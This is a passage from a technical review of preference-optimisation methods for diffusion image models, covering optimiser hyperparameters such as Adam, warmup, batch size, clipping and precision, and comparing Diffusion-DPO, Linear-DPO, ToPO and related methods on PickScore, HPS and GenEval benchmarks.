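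The larger figure seems more plausible. Adam normally moves a weight by no more than about $\eta$ per step, so 2,000 steps at $10^{-8}$ would change it by at most about $2\times10^{-5}$. Linear-DPO can change a weight by that much in four steps. Such a small change is unlikely to have produced the distorted images that Fu and colleagues saw with plain Diffusion-DPO. Before copying a rate, a developer should check whether the training script multiplies it by the batch size.

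### Changing beta without changing the learning rate

The formula in *Diffusion-RPO* lowers the learning rate as $\beta$ rises. This is correct for plain gradient descent, where doubling $\beta$ doubles the first step. The next table compares three scales at a fixed learning rate. The last column shows how much of its starting weight a pair keeps after the gap between its two errors shifts by 0.001 in the right direction.

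| Scale $\kappa$ | First step, plain gradient descent | First step, Adam | Weight remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 1 | 76% |
| 2,500 | 1 | 1 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 1.3% |

With Adam, then, a larger $\beta$ mainly makes pairs stop contributing to the gradient sooner. Scaling the learning rate by $1/\beta$ slows training further, since raising $\beta$ from 2,000 to 5,000 then cuts every step by 60 per cent. *Diffusion-RPO* nevertheless uses AdamW for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Adafactor for SDXL. Adafactor needs less memory but, like Adam, divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size.

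In TCSM, changing $\beta$ alters the direction of the gradient, which Adam does not cancel.

Adam can also hide saturation, because its steps can stay large when few pairs still contribute. As pairs saturate, the average gradient shrinks, but so does $\sqrt{\hat v}$, which Adam divides by. This takes about 20 steps with a second momentum parameter of 0.95, and about 1,000 with the common default of 0.999. The pairs that still contribute include the mislabelled ones, and a decaying learning rate, as in LLaDA 1.5, limits how far they move the model. Weight decay does not do the same job, because it pulls weights towards zero instead of towards the reference model. With LLaDA 1.5's settings, it would shrink a weight by less than 0.003 per cent over the whole run.

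### What warmup does

On Adam's first step, the running averages contain only the current gradient, so $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for almost every weight. Even a weight whose gradient is pure noise moves by the full learning rate. Later, noisy gradients partly cancel in $\hat m$ but not in $\hat v$, and with a first momentum parameter of 0.9, that weight typically moves less than a quarter as far per step.

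Linear warmup raises the learning rate gradually while these averages form. Without it, a weight could move by ten times the learning rate in the first ten steps. LLaDA 1.5's 15-step warmup reduces this to 3.7 times, and Linear-DPO's 200-step warmup to 0.3 times.

Bad early steps are particularly hard to undo in pairwise training. Random weight changes tend to raise the denoising errors on both images by similar amounts, and the pairwise loss, unlike BCE, does not push the model to repair this damage.

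*MallowsPO* (2024) uses the original DPO settings for language models: RMSprop, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 150 warmup steps and, in its sentiment experiment, a batch size of 64. Warmup is especially important with RMSprop because the standard PyTorch version starts its average of squared gradients at zero and does not correct for this. With default settings and no warmup, the first step would be ten times the learning rate.

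None of these papers varies warmup alone, so they provide no evidence that a warmup of 15 steps is better than one of 200 steps or 10 per cent of the run. The argument for warmup is based on how the optimisers work.

### Batch size

Each pair's gradient depends on a random time step and random noise, and averaging over four times as many pairs halves the standard deviation. All else being equal, Linear-DPO's gradients, averaged over 128 pairs, are four times as noisy as gradients averaged over 2,048. LLaDA 1.5 uses only 64 pairs but averages over eight masked copies of each answer.

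Scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size is a rule for plain gradient descent. When gradient noise dominates, Adam's steps have roughly the same length at any batch size, and quadrupling the batch only about doubles the useful progress per step. Scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size is then a better rule, so going from 64 to 2,048 pairs would raise the learning rate about sixfold instead of 32-fold.

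Few GPUs can hold 2,048 pairs at once, so developers add up gradients from smaller batches before each update. Fu and colleagues timed this on one A100 with 128 batches of 16 pairs. One Diffusion-DPO update took 183 seconds, so 2,000 updates would take about four days. Kang and colleagues spread the same batch over four GPUs and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 1,000 steps and SDXL for 600.

Gradient accumulation gives the same gradient as one large batch only if each pair's loss is independent of the others. Diffusion-KTO's threshold is an average over samples, so the size of the small batches affects the gradient. According to Kang and colleagues, its original recipe used two samples on each of four GPUs and no accumulation. Software must also keep the two samples of a pair together, so VeRL-Omni requires an even number of samples in each small batch and turns off shuffling.

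### Clipping and numerical precision

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold, often 1. Li and colleagues say that the large scale in Diffusion-DPO makes clipping necessary. The scale also changes the effect of a given threshold. Suppose the gradients of a pair's two errors differ by a vector of length 0.01. With a scale of $\kappa=2{,}500$, the starting gradient has length 12.5, and clipping cuts it to 1. With $\kappa=50$, its length is 0.25 and clipping has no effect. At a large scale, clipping may therefore give almost every batch's gradient the same length, whereas at a small scale it shortens only the rare, unusually long gradients.

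Numerical precision matters because the signal is a small difference between nearly equal numbers. In the worked example for Diffusion-DPO, the two models' errors differed by at most 0.0004, and the logit was 1.5. The 16-bit format BF16 can represent numbers near 0.2 only in steps of about 0.001, so rounding the four errors to BF16 before subtracting them changes the logit to 2.4. FP16, which has finer steps in this range, gives 1.53. Computing the errors and their differences in 32 bits avoids the problem with almost no overhead. The two models should also run at the same precision, or differences in rounding will be counted as reward.

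BF16 weights near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so rounding would erase an update of 0.00002. Mixed-precision training normally prevents this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. Linear-DPO used mixed precision with FP16, and Fu and colleagues ran their timing test in BF16, but neither compared precisions.

### Which settings have evidence behind them

Most numbers in the table of recipes are choices that the papers report without an ablation. LLaDA 1.5's developers did no hyperparameter search because they lacked the hardware. Zhang and colleagues varied TCSM's $\beta$ but reported only one optimiser recipe. Kang and colleagues took their settings for Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-KTO and DSPO from earlier papers.

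Li and colleagues tested the scale in Linear-DPO. HPSv3 is a newer version of the automatic preference measure HPS.

| Scale $\kappa$ | SD 1.5, PickScore | SDXL, PickScore | SD3-Medium, HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.32 | 22.48 | 12.25 |
| 250 | 21.64 | 22.55 | 12.49 |
| 500 | 21.41 | 22.70 | 12.78 |
| 1,000 | 21.57 | 22.59 | 12.67 |
| 2,000 | 21.43 | 22.38 | 12.39 |

The two larger models peak clearly at 500. The scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 go up and down, so the small lead of 250 over 1,000 could easily be noise.

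The most thorough test of learning rate and $\beta$ together used autoregressive models. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, across a grid of values for both settings. At four billion parameters, the best and worst combinations differed by 295 Elo points, while the gain from DPO itself was 176. The worst combinations made the model worse than it was before DPO.

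Settings that worked well for one model or dataset often did not work well for another. For the two largest models, the best combination on one preference dataset was the worst of the nine tested on another. The best learning rate also tended to be lower for larger models, though it rose between the two smallest. Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination only once, and none of their models was a diffusion model. Still, their results are a good reason to tune the two settings together for each new model and dataset.

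Short runs can reduce the compute needed to compare hyperparameter combinations. After about 30 per cent of training, the ranking of combinations had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size.

### What to watch during training

Validation loss is a poor guide for choosing hyperparameters. In the same study, the combination with the lowest validation loss gave a model that was, on average, about halfway between the best and worst. Losses at different values of $\beta$ are also not comparable. The quantities below are more informative, especially when a developer computes them on the same held-out pairs with the same noise or masks each time.

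| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before the first update | Not 0.69 for a pairwise loss, or 1.39 for TCSM with $\beta=1$ | The two models receive different noise, masks or precision |
| Preferred sample's error or log ratio, relative to the reference | Error rises or log ratio falls | The push on the rejected sample is too strong, or the learning rate is too high |
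| Rejected sample's error | Rises much faster than the preferred error falls | The model widens the gap by getting worse |
| Average sigmoid weight | Near 0 early in the run | Most pairs have saturated, and $\beta$ may be too large |
| Gap between the two errors | Does not widen | The learning rate is too low, or noise hides the signal |
| Share of updates that clipping shortens | Close to 100% | The threshold is too low for this scale |
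| Variance of the score across masks (text models) | Large compared with the score | Too few masked copies |
| Images or answers for fixed prompts | Scores peak and then fall, or outputs look alike | Training has run too long |

Fu and colleagues use two of these curves to set the slack $\mu$ in Diffusion-SDPO early in training. If the preferred error drifts upwards or oscillates, they raise $\mu$, which weakens the push on the rejected image. If the preferred error is stable but the gap has stopped widening, they lower $\mu$ in small steps.

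## How the methods compare in experiments

Most papers on preference training for image models fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5) and the larger SDXL on the Pick-a-Pic v2 dataset, generate images for held-out prompts, and average the scores that several automatic models give the images. The results depend heavily on the starting model, the baseline and the scorer.

### The common test and its scorers

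Pick-a-Pic records which of two images users preferred for the same prompt. About 12 per cent of the comparisons are ties. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing them leaves 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts. The usual test prompts are 500 from Pick-a-Pic, 1,632 from PartiPrompts, and either 400 or 3,200 from HPDv2, a dataset from the makers of the HPS v2 score.

PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward are reward models of the kind used in RLHF, made by fine-tuning vision–language models on human comparisons. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, point out that PickScore was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic. A high PickScore after training on Pick-a-Pic therefore shows that the diffusion model has learned the tastes of that dataset's users, who may not be typical.

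Two other common scorers are CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates the image without using the prompt. Neither predicts preferences. CLIP also shares its text encoder with SD 1.5, one of the models under test. In *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning SD 1.5 on a few hundred attractive images lowered its CLIP score. They suggest that the model had drifted away from what it shares with CLIP, so a lower score may not mean that the images match their prompts less well.

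PickScore differences look small, but they can be converted into predicted human preferences because the score is a Bradley–Terry reward. When Fu and colleagues tested Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5 with HPDv2 prompts, its average lead over the original model was 0.43, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 60 per cent. (Some papers divide the score by 100.) Its PickScore win rate was higher, at 76 per cent, because win rates based on a scorer count even the smallest lead as a full win.

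Scores from different papers are not comparable. For the original SDXL on Pick-a-Pic prompts, Li and colleagues report a PickScore of 22.29, Fu and colleagues 22.42 and Xu and colleagues 21.87, a range wider than the gain from most preference methods. Copying scores from one paper to another can therefore mislead. Li and colleagues had no access to the code or weights for the DMPO method, so they copied its PickScore of 21.65 for SD 1.5 from the original paper. Fu and colleagues implemented DMPO themselves and measured 21.10.

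### Supervised fine-tuning as a baseline

The next table gives Li and colleagues' results on Pick-a-Pic prompts. A dash means that they did not test the method on that model.

| Method | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.75 | 0.10 | 22.29 | 0.76 |
| SFT on preferred images | 21.37 | 0.63 | 21.71 | 0.65 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.19 | 0.31 | 22.71 | 0.95 |
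| Diffusion-KTO | 21.36 | 0.67 | – | – |
| DSPO | 21.38 | 0.69 | – | – |
| MaPO | – | – | 22.32 | 0.85 |
| Linear-DPO | 21.77 | 0.81 | 22.83 | 1.10 |

On SD 1.5, SFT beats Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-KTO and DSPO also beat Diffusion-DPO, but their PickScores only match SFT's. A paper that compared them only with Diffusion-DPO would attribute to their losses a gain that simple imitation also provides. On SDXL, however, SFT does worse than the original model and Diffusion-DPO does better.

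Xu and colleagues found the same reversal on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear. On SD 1.5, the average score was 0.438 for the original model, 0.459 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.488 for SFT. On SDXL, the scores were 0.578, 0.592 and 0.546, in the same order. GenEval doesn't use a preference model, so the reversal isn't an artefact of PickScore and similar models.

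The likely reason, as with DSPO, is that SDXL already makes better images than those in Pick-a-Pic, many of which came from early generators such as SD 1.4 and SD 1.5. If the two images in a pair score 3 and 5 for quality, imitating the better one helps a model whose own images average 4 but harms one whose images average 7. Diffusion-DPO learns from the difference between the two images, which can still improve the stronger model.

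That protection has limits. Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a flow-matching model, on three datasets of increasing quality. HPDv3 contains images from both old and newer generators, and its filtered version keeps 210,008 pairs drawn from real images and the output of four strong models. The table gives HPS v3 scores; the original model scored 12.18.

| Training data | SFT | Diffusion-DPO | Linear-DPO |
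|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 11.35 | 11.59 | 11.84 |
| HPDv3 | 11.76 | 12.31 | 12.46 |
| HPDv3, filtered | 11.99 | 13.27 | 13.62 |

With Pick-a-Pic, all three methods made the model worse. Better data helped Diffusion-DPO more than switching to Linear-DPO did. Another of Li and colleagues' tables gives 12.84 instead of 13.27 for what seems to be the same Diffusion-DPO model, but the comparison holds with either figure. SFT lowered the score even with the filtered data, some of which came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium itself, so image quality may not fully explain the drop.

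The model that DPO starts from also matters. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned SD 1.5 on the 500 Pick-a-Pic images with the highest HPS v2 scores and then applied Diffusion-DPO. They compared the resulting model with their own method, Diffusion-DRO, which treats those 500 images as good examples and the model's current output as bad ones. A lower win rate for Diffusion-DRO means that the model it was compared with performed better.

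| Opponent of Diffusion-DRO | Win rate by PickScore | Win rate by ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Original SD 1.5 | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| Released Diffusion-DPO | 78.4% | 84.2% |
| SFT on 500 images | 71.2% | 57.8% |
| The same SFT, then Diffusion-DPO | 64.0% | 56.2% |

Five hundred well-chosen images improved SD 1.5 more than Diffusion-DPO did with the whole dataset. Adding Diffusion-DPO afterwards still helped, at least on PickScore. Wu and colleagues left HPS v2 out of the evaluation because they had used it to choose the images.

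### Conflicting results on SDXL

Fu and colleagues found almost no PickScore gain from Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, but two other groups found a clear gain. The table shows the change from the score each group measured for the original model.

| Test prompts | Li and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | +0.42 | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| PartiPrompts | +0.29 | +0.26 | +0.02 |
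| HPDv2 | +0.37 | +0.34 | −0.02 |

Training noise is too small to explain the gap. When Xu and colleagues trained Diffusion-DPO on SDXL three times, the PickScores had a standard deviation of 0.05. The choice of prompts doesn't explain the gap either, because it appears on all three prompt sets.

Sampling settings are also an unlikely cause. Fu and colleagues used 50 denoising steps and a classifier-free guidance scale of 7.5. Xu and colleagues found the gain with the same guidance scale and 30 steps, and Li and colleagues found it with 50 steps and each model's default guidance.

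The remaining possible explanation is a difference in model weights. All three groups say they used released checkpoints where these existed, which should mean they tested the same Diffusion-DPO model. Yet their results disagree only for Diffusion-DPO on SDXL. They agree closely for Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5, where the gains on Pick-a-Pic prompts were 0.36 to 0.44, and for MaPO on SDXL, where the gains were 0 to 0.08. Fu and colleagues' SDXL Diffusion-DPO model also gained about half as much ImageReward as the others', as one would expect from a model with less preference training. Fu and colleagues may have tested different weights, but this is a guess. Hong and colleagues' finding that MaPO and Diffusion-DPO tied on PickScore fits the weaker result.

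In Fu and colleagues' tests, Diffusion-SDPO's safeguarded version of Diffusion-DPO beat the original SDXL by 0.13 to 0.18, less than plain Diffusion-DPO gained in the other two papers. Diffusion-SDPO's advantage on SDXL may therefore depend on a weak baseline. Its advantage on SD 1.5 is more secure because the baseline there agrees with other measurements.

### Human judgements and the limits of automatic scores

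Xu and colleagues ran a blind study on SDXL with 16 participants and 300 prompts. Their method, ToPO, weights some image regions and noise levels more heavily than others in the Diffusion-DPO loss. It measures where the reference model's denoising errors differ between the two images in each pair, and gives more weight to regions that the network's attention links to words in the prompt.

| ToPO's win rate, with ties allowed | Overall preference | Visual appeal | Faithfulness to prompt |
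|---|---|---|---|
| Against original SDXL | 66.0% | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| Against Diffusion-DPO | 63.3% | 70.7% | 65.3% |

Some automatic scores did not reflect this preference. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, ToPO and Diffusion-DPO had almost the same PickScore (22.27 and 22.26), and ToPO's aesthetic score was slightly lower. ToPO did score higher on HPS v2 and ImageReward.

ToPO also beat Diffusion-DPO nearly as often as it beat the original SDXL. This suggests that the raters saw little difference between Diffusion-DPO and the original SDXL, although Xu and colleagues did not compare them directly. But in the study by Jiang, Wen and Liu, people chose Diffusion-DPO's images considerably more often than the original model's.

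Xu and colleagues' results on SD 1.5 need confirmation. They describe Diffusion-DPO and ToPO as starting from the same supervised model, which had an ImageReward of 0.64. After training, ToPO averaged 0.81 and Diffusion-DPO 0.25. If so, Diffusion-DPO undid most of the benefit of supervised fine-tuning, a loss Wu and colleagues did not see. The 0.25 is also the score of the released Diffusion-DPO model.

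In a study by Wu and colleagues, raters recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk preferred Diffusion-DRO to the original SD 1.5 on 75 per cent of questions, to Diffusion-KTO on 66.7 per cent and to Diffusion-DPO on 56.7 per cent. Both Diffusion-KTO and Diffusion-DPO had started from the supervised model. These rates are close to the averages from automatic scorers, which Wu and colleagues take as support for the scorers. But all three percentages are multiples of one sixtieth, so there may have been only 60 questions per comparison. The standard error for the comparison with Diffusion-DPO would then be more than six percentage points, too large to show that Diffusion-DRO was better.

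A scorer is less trustworthy for evaluating a model if it influenced that model's training. Lee and colleagues applied DPO to SDXL using pairs chosen by VILA, an aesthetic scorer. The new model beat the original 81.8 per cent of the time on VILA, but only 46.4 per cent of the time on VQAScore, which measures whether an image matches its prompt. An evaluation using VILA alone would have missed this decline in prompt matching.

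A milder form of this concern applies to the Stable Diffusion 3 Medium results, because HPS v3 and the HPDv3 training data come from the same project. Across 2,532 prompts, Linear-DPO beat the original model 78.4 per cent of the time by HPS v3. Its win rate was 60 to 62 per cent by PickScore, HPS v2, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, and 49.6 per cent by CLIP. Since four other scorers also favoured Linear-DPO, the improvement seems real, but the HPS v3 figure probably overstates it.

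These scorers also can't detect a loss of diversity, because they judge one image at a time. A model could produce almost the same picture for every random seed and still score well. Xu and colleagues generated a single image per prompt for their main scores, and Wu and colleagues generated five but kept only the one with the median PickScore. Shekhar and colleagues measured pixel differences and found that their entropy term increased variety, but these measurements don't show how much variety plain Diffusion-DPO had removed. That would require generating many images per prompt with the original and fine-tuned models and comparing the spread.

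### Online reinforcement learning and industrial use

Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed dataset, whereas online reinforcement learning generates new images throughout training and scores them with a reward model. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a basic version, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which treats denoising steps as actions, as D3PO does, and updates the model in the direction

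$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(c,x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

Each step on a path becomes more likely in proportion to the reward of the final image. A related method, DPOK, adds a KL penalty.

In online training, the training images improve with the model, so they don't become outdated. However, the developer must run the full sampler repeatedly, store the paths and cope with noisy gradients. Every update also uses the reward model, which gives the generator more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. Liu and colleagues judge that reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation and DPO a moderate amount. They recommend DPO when preference data exist but a reward model would be unreliable or expensive. These are general judgements, and a fair test would give both approaches the same starting model, prompts and amount of computation.

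Lee and colleagues tested the effect of the training data by changing only the data. They had SDXL generate 16 images for each of about 58,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts, and used PickScore to choose the best and worst of each set. DPO on these pairs reached a PickScore of 22.74, against 22.71 for Diffusion-DPO trained on the human choices. It did slightly better on the aesthetic scorer VILA and slightly worse on VQAScore, at 0.825 against 0.834. Machine-labelled images from the current model can therefore replace older human comparisons with little loss in automatic scores, though PickScore was itself trained on those human choices.

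Wu and colleagues' results give some indirect evidence about training on fresh images. They compared Diffusion-DRO with SPO, which samples new images during training, and with the released Diffusion-DPO. By PickScore, Diffusion-DRO won 62.8 per cent of the time against SPO and 78.4 per cent against Diffusion-DPO. By CLIP, it won 71.4 per cent of the time against SPO and 41.4 per cent against Diffusion-DPO. SPO thus looks stronger than Diffusion-DPO on preference and weaker on matching the prompt, but the cause may be its step-by-step reward model rather than its fresh images.

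Stability AI applied Diffusion-DPO to its large Stable Diffusion 3 models and also used DPO-tuned models when distilling SD3-Turbo, a faster version that needs fewer sampling steps. Liu and colleagues call this alignment stage pivotal to the model's results, but Stable Diffusion 3 also had a new architecture, so its benchmark scores don't show how much DPO contributed.

Later results from companies are mixed. In 2025, Fu and colleagues at Alibaba tried preference training with about 33,000 pairs on Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images.

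| Model | HPS v2 | GenEval | DPG-Bench (detailed prompts) | ImgEdit (editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 29.86 | 0.89 | 83.72 | 4.00 |
| With Diffusion-DPO | 29.97 | 0.88 | 83.78 | 4.01 |
| With Diffusion-SDPO | 30.82 | 0.89 | 84.84 | 4.11 |

Plain Diffusion-DPO had almost no effect here, but on FLUX.1-dev it caused the collapse described earlier. Both models were already strong, and neither showed the clear gain that Li and Xu and their colleagues measured on SDXL.

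Some current tools combine the two approaches. VeRL-Omni's Qwen-Image example keeps the simple pairwise loss but trains on pairs the model generates itself, so the images match the model's current ability. This again requires a reward model.
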